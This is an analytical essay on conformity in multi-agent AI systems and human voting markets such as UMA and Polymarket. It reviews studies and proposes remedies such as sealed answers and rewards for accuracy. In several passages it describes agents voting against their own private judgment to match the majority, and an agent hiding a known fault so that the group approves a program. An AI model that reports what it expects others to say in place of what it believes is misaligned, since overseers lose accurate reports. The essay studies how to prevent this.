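Most of the language models in the conformity experiments had nothing to gain by agreeing, but the designer of a system of many agents decides whether its agents do. Suppose 100 agents vote on whether a company met a deadline, and all of them know that it didn't. Each gains a point if its vote matches the majority's and loses a point otherwise, so each should vote the way it expects most of the others to vote, even if that means voting "yes". Unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" votes are both equilibria. Both earn the group 100 points, so the designer couldn't tell from the scores that the group had voted for a falsehood. In Morris and Shin's rule for mixing truth and expectation, this scoring sets r at 1, which gives the truth no weight of its own.

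### Voters who earn money by matching the majority

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, sends disputed outcomes to a voting system called UMA. People who own UMA's digital tokens deposit them as a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. In a guide for voters, UMA (2024) says the correct vote is "determined by what the consensus of voters chose". Anyone who votes differently or doesn't vote loses 0.05% of their stake to those who voted with the consensus. A survey of prediction markets, *SoK* (2025), calls this a Keynesian beauty contest.

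The system relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an answer people converge on without communicating. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* argues that the truth is often the most obvious one if voters can't see each other's answers. According to UMA's technical documentation, *DVM 2.0*, the penalties strengthen this focal point. But they strengthen whichever answer voters expect to win, even if it is false. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, describes "phony focal points", where voters back a mistake because they think most others believe it, and notes that these can be perfectly stable.

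The truth usually wins. UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident, according to DL News. Hochgürtel objects that cases reach a vote because no answer is obvious. That is true of some, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges in their data concerned answers submitted too early, which is easy to check.

A fairly clear-cut failure occurred in March 2025 in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million of trading. Someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, someone else challenged this, and voters upheld the proposal. *SoK* suggests, with this dispute as an example, that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large token holders visibly back a wrong answer.

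However, nobody recorded what the voters privately believed. Some may have misread the rules, and large holders may have had bets on "yes". *SoK* reports that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reported that nine holders had half of the voting power. If a few wallets can decide the outcome, a false result doesn't require a whole group of voters to second-guess one another. The penalty for voting with the minority is also small. A voter with $100,000 staked loses $50, while a bet on the outcome could be worth far more.

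A larger dispute in the summer of 2025 is weaker evidence. In a market with $242 million of trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that at least 92% of the voting power went against "yes" in each of three votes. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A voter who thought Zelensky's outfit was a suit might still have voted against "yes" because they expected others to follow that precedent. But a voter who thought it wasn't a suit would have cast the same vote, and people still disagree about whether it was one.

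### AI judges and the majority answer

Language models can also settle prediction-market questions. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results for 1,189 questions that a betting exchange had already settled. When the models answered independently and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the panel was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident, mistaken models that talked others out of correct answers.

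If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 90% of the time. Kota's panel gained much less because its members tended to get the same questions wrong (their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69).

The debate result isn't a beauty contest, because nobody rewarded these models for agreeing. A designer would create one by scoring other agents against the panel's majority answer. About one in six of those answers would be wrong, and an agent that knew the right answer would still score higher by predicting the panel's. Similarly, if a model's reward in training depends on matching the majority, training will favour whatever answer the majority tends to give, and the model may learn to predict that answer without forming any belief about the other agents.

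### Recording what agents think, expect and do

To find out why a group acts on a falsehood, a designer can privately question a copy of each agent just before it acts, then compare the copy's answers with what the original does. The copy gives its own answer, then predicts how many of the others would give that answer in private and how many will give it in public. The designer should score the copies' answers for accuracy alone, because rewarding agreement would encourage the copies to give the answer they expect from others instead of the one they believe.

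In an invented example, a hundred agents vote on whether to release a software update with a serious fault, and each earns a reward for voting with the majority. In private, 90 of them say the group should hold the update back. On average, they predict that 40 will vote to hold it back. In the vote, 35 do.

Only ten agents got the answer wrong in private, so confusion explains at most ten of the 65 wrong votes, and at least 55 agents voted against their own judgment. The prediction of 40% is close to correct as a forecast of the vote, but it would be 50 points too low as an estimate of what the others privately think. The designer therefore has to ask agents about both the others' votes and their private opinions.

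| Right in private | Expect others to be right in private | Expect others to vote correctly | Vote correctly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | Confusion about the update |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 35% | Agents misjudge what the others think, and their wrong votes make the forecast come true |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 35% | Agents know that the others know, and correctly expect them to vote wrongly anyway |
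| 90% | 90% | 90% | 35% | Something other than beliefs about the group |

Telling the agents that 90 of them privately oppose the release should help in the second row. In the third row they already know this, so an announcement would help only if it changed what each agent expected the others to do. Changing the reward would be more reliable.

Averages can hide differences between individual agents. If every agent predicts 40%, all of them should vote for release to earn the reward, so their predictions can't explain why 35 didn't. But if 35 agents predict 70% and vote correctly, while 65 predict about 24% and vote wrongly, the average is still 40% and each agent's vote fits its own prediction.

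Even that pattern could arise if agents decide how to vote and then assume that others will do the same. To rule this out, the designer can rerun the vote with a reward for being right instead of for matching. If correct votes rise from 35 to about 90, the old reward was causing the problem. If they stay near 35, the agents are probably copying one another or have misunderstood the vote. Each test needs many separate groups because agents in the same group influence each other, so a group of a hundred counts as one observation of group behavior. In the mixed forecasting markets, for example, the same six models produced bubbles in about half of the runs.

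### Tests on copies of one model

Designers often test a model alone or with copies of itself, which can miss how it behaves in a mixed group. In an invented example, every agent knows the right answer but acts on it only if enough of the group did so in the previous round. Model A requires at least 30% of the group to have done so, and model B requires at least 60%. In every group, half of the agents start out acting correctly.

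| Group | After one round | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 70% A, 30% B | 70% correct | 100% correct |
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| 20% A, 80% B | 20% correct | 0% correct |
| All B | 0% correct | 0% correct |

In the fourth group, the A agents act correctly for one round, see that only 20% of the group did the same, and stop. Tests on copies of a single model would have shown only that A reaches the right answer and B doesn't. Testing every mixture isn't practical, since six models can fill six places in 462 different combinations. It may be easier to measure how each model responds as more or fewer of the others act correctly, and then calculate what a mixture would do. That works only if agents respond to how many others act correctly, rather than to who those others are or what they argue.

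Group size also matters. Flint and colleagues studied copies of four models playing a naming game. In each encounter, two agents each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Rewarding agreement was harmless in principle, because both words were equally good.

The groups often settled on a word that the agents hadn't favoured individually. With 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened the models' initial preferences, sometimes created a preference where there had been almost none, and sometimes reversed one. All four models started out roughly balanced between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

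Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", their chance of settling on "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and effectively 100% in groups of 1,000. A designer who tested only three agents would expect the result to vary between runs, but a large deployment would almost always settle on the same word. In one case, group size also reversed the preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

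To reach these sizes, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched smaller runs with the models themselves. The study covers only groups of identical models making choices with no right answer, so it doesn't show when a mixed group will abandon a fact.

De Marzo and colleagues also varied group size, from 20 to 500 copies of one model. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, and the agents' own leanings tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat more likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members lean against.

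Results from people may not carry over to models either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding experiment first run on financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, models herded more than people, so neither group is consistently more independent.

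### Sealed answers and outside checks

The easiest remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any discussion. In the software example, a count of the sealed private answers would have given the correct result by 90 to 10, even if the agents' beliefs about one another had stayed the same. Kota's results also support using independent answers, though they come from three models and one set of questions. Agents that answer independently can't correct one another, but a designer can keep the sealed answers on file and allow discussion afterwards.

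Keeping answers secret doesn't help much if the reward still depends on agreement, because an agent can guess the majority's answer without seeing it. UMA hides votes for the first 24 hours, but it also hosts a public discussion of each dispute, where large token holders can announce how they plan to vote. The voting app displays this discussion.

Rewarding accuracy removes an agent's reason to guess what the others will say, but someone has to find out the right answer. Checking a random sample of questions may be enough if the penalty for a wrong answer is large. Suppose an agent is sure that all the others will answer wrongly, and that it loses 1 point for being in the minority on an unchecked question. If 5% of questions are checked, the penalty for a wrong answer on a checked question has to be more than 19 points, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. A much smaller penalty is enough for an agent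 that is unsure how the majority will answer.

Liu and colleagues designed a voting system in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can put down a deposit and ask for an outside review, and voters who backed a wrong result lose their stake. The system accepts a market only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. Liu and colleagues proved that manipulation is then unprofitable, and estimated the system's cost from past Polymarket and UMA data. For 99% of the accepted markets, attracting enough voters would take a reward of at most about $120 under their middle assumptions, and less than $500 under the most expensive ones. But this is a simulation, and it assumes that the outside reviewers get the answer right. In Franzen and Mader's version of Asch's experiment, paying people for correct answers reduced conformity only modestly.

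### Filters against harmful conformity

A designer might instead let agents discuss freely and block only the harmful changes of mind. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is hard. A change is harmful if the agent's first answer was right and helpful if that answer was wrong, so a filter can separate the two only if it can detect whether the first answer was right.

Hu tested this mainly on small open models and multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw a summary of invented peers who disagreed, and answered again. Signals such as the model's stated confidence ranked a right first answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. The models' written reasons for changing their answers predicted which changes were harmful no better than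 chance. Hu also adjusted the models' internal states to make them rely more or less on their first answers, but this raised or lowered harmful and helpful changes together.

When models revised their answers in response to one another, the group's initial answers mattered most. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference, and groups of different models did worse than their best member. In Hu's model of this process, a filter would have to rank answers correctly about 96% of the time to prevent the collapse, but Hu regards the model as illustrative, so the figure is only a rough guide.

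These limits apply when agents lose track of the right answer. If an agent still gives the right answer in private, the designer can use that answer and doesn't need a filter. Hu's experiments don't distinguish agents that changed their minds from agents that only went along with the panel. Hu found that a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a divided one. Agents should therefore see the real spread of opinion rather than a summary that makes it look unanimous. Hu also recommends an outside verifier, such as a tool that can check the answer, but didn't test one.

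### Publishing what the group knows

If agents misjudge what the others think, the designer can publish the private answers. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which Saudi men learned how many of their neighbours approved of women working. That study concerned people's opinions, so it only indirectly supports doing the same with AI agents that know a fact. Publishing the answers takes little effort, but it will do harm if most of them are wrong. In Hu's groups, agents would have seen a mistaken majority. A designer should check a sample of the answers before publishing the count.

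### Breaking up synchronised action

Agents can also cause damage by doing the same thing at once, whatever they believe. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers that manage many people's savings and sell shares automatically when markets become volatile or a client's losses grow. Kohli measured how far their trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

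| Change to the advisers | Effect on the worst market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers instead of one dominant one | no measurable change |
| Random noise added to each adviser's views | up to 12% worse |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on total selling per day | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Different selling thresholds for different clients | 52% smaller |
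| Spread trades, different thresholds and a moderate limit | 63% smaller |

Using more providers didn't help because advisers' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, while the automatic rules make everyone sell shares in general. Having more providers does help if one of them fails. When Kohli fed false news to the largest provider's advisers, prices fell more than five times as far as when the same news reached one of ten equal providers.

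The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, though when Kohli used the strictest daily limit alone, it was in force on more than half of all days. The main weakness is that the simulated advisers follow fixed rules and aren't language models. They don't anticipate one another, so the simulation can't show what would happen if some advisers learned that others were selling slowly and sold ahead of them. Kohli acknowledges that other traders might do this.

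| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed answers | Language models judging past events (Kota) | Fewer chances to correct mistakes |
| Rewards based on outside checks | Proof and simulation (Liu and colleagues), small effect in people | Someone has to establish the truth |
| Publishing private answers | A field experiment with people | Spreads the error if most are wrong |
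| Filters on changes of mind | Language models, mostly negative (Hu) | Blocks helpful changes too |
| Staggered, varied actions | Simulation with fixed rules (Kohli) | Slower action, and others may trade ahead |

Which remedies to try first depends on measurements of the agents' private beliefs. Sealed answers and rewards for accuracy suit agents that are right in private, and the two are easy to combine. If most agents are wrong in private, only new information about the fact will help.

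### When agents should coordinate

Some tasks mainly require agreement. Agents that exchange files have to use the same format, and agents in the naming game lost points whenever their words differed. Rewarding agreement makes sense in these tasks because no outside fact makes one choice correct. Coordination can also protect a group that knows the truth. In the simulated bank runs by Fu and colleagues, many of the banks survived because depositors made binding promises to stay, and a rule that made depositors act more independently might have removed that protection.

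Many real tasks contain both kinds of decision. A team of agents writing software has to agree on how the program's parts connect, and also has to report whether it works. If the designer rewards consensus on both, an agent that finds a fault has a reason to keep quiet when it expects the others to approve the program. The designer can avoid this by rewarding agreement only on the connections and checking the reports against tests that the agents can't change.
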